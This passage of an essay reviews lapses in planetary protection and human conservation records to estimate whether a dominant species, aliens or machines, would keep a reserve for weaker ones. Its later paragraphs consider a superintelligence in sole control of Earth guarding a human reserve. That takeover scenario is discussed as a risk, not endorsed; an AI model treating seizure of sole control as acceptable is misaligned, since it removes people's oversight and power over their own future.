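Compliance with planetary protection rules has been good but not perfect. Before the Curiosity rover left for Mars in 2011, engineers opened a sterile box of drill bits without consulting NASA's planetary protection officer in time, and the agency had to declare places with ice off limits to the rover. In 2019 an Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, tiny animals that tolerate extreme conditions, which an American foundation had added without telling the Israelis. The tardigrades presumably did no harm, because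 the Moon is lifeless. A similar act on Mars or Europa could be impossible to undo, because microbes that found a habitable spot would spread by themselves.

Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, Crawford's co-author on the zoo hypothesis, argued in *The Overprotection of Mars* (2013) that the expense of keeping Earth microbes off Mars is pointless. Meteorites have carried material from Earth to Mars for billions of years, so any microbe able to live there has probably arrived already, and one that cannot live there does no harm. But a microbe that could live on Mars might not have survived the trip by meteorite, which is much harsher than the trip by spacecraft.

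The quarantine of Mars will be harder to maintain when people want to land there. A human body contains tens of trillions of bacteria, and no spacesuit or habitat is perfectly sealed, so a crew could not meet a contamination limit written for robots. In 2020, NASA announced that it would develop new rules for crewed missions, and it loosened the rules for most of the Moon. Musk, who takes comfort from our treatment of chimpanzees, founded SpaceX to settle Mars. One settlement could end the quarantine of the whole planet, even if everyone else observed it.

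### Forecasting from one species

These records cover hundreds of peoples, thousands of parks and dozens of spacecraft, but only one powerful species. One example can't tell us much about what share of such species would keep a lasting reserve for weaker ones, and it isn't clear whether humans should count as a success or a failure. If we start by treating every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, counting humans as a success raises our best estimate to 67 percent, with a 95 percent range of 16 to 99. If we count them as a failure, the range is 1 to 84 percent.

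The record is also short. Brazil's no-contact policy has lasted 39 years. A policy with a 2 percent chance of ending each year would last that long about 45 percent of the time, so the record doesn't rule out a risk of that size. The chance of such a policy lasting a thousand years would be about one in 600 million. Ball's keepers would have had to keep the yearly risk lower than that 2 percent for millions of years, and fast-thinking digital minds would face the same long-term risk much sooner.

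Our failures are easier to generalize to other agents than our successes. People who seized a forest kept the timber, while the benefits of leaving it alone went to others. Penalties came late or were too small, and officials relaxed the rules when the land became valuable. Any group of agents with competing interests could run into the same problems, with or without human feelings. But restraint that required sacrifice usually depended on people who cared about the deaths of strangers or liked gorillas. Planetary protection is the main exception, though so far it has required people to give up very little.

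This conclusion is less discouraging because many human failures came from weakness and poverty, not only greed. Funai cannot patrol the whole Amazon, and some of the people who clear forest have few other ways to make a living. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that conservation may often lose to other goals only because our technology is limited. A superintelligence in sole control of the Earth could guard a reserve against everyone and meet its own needs elsewhere. It would then be like a rich country with no loggers, and the most hopeful part of the human record is how rich countries treat land they don't need.

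How far these precedents apply depends on whether the keepers are aliens or machines. Aliens may share none of our sentiments, so we can infer little about their behaviour from ours beyond the problems that all competitors face. Machines that learned from human writing would know why Possuelo stopped making contact and might have absorbed some of his concern, although Yudkowsky and Soares regard conservation as a human quirk that machines would probably lack. But the machines would start out on land they could use, like the planners on Great Nicobar.
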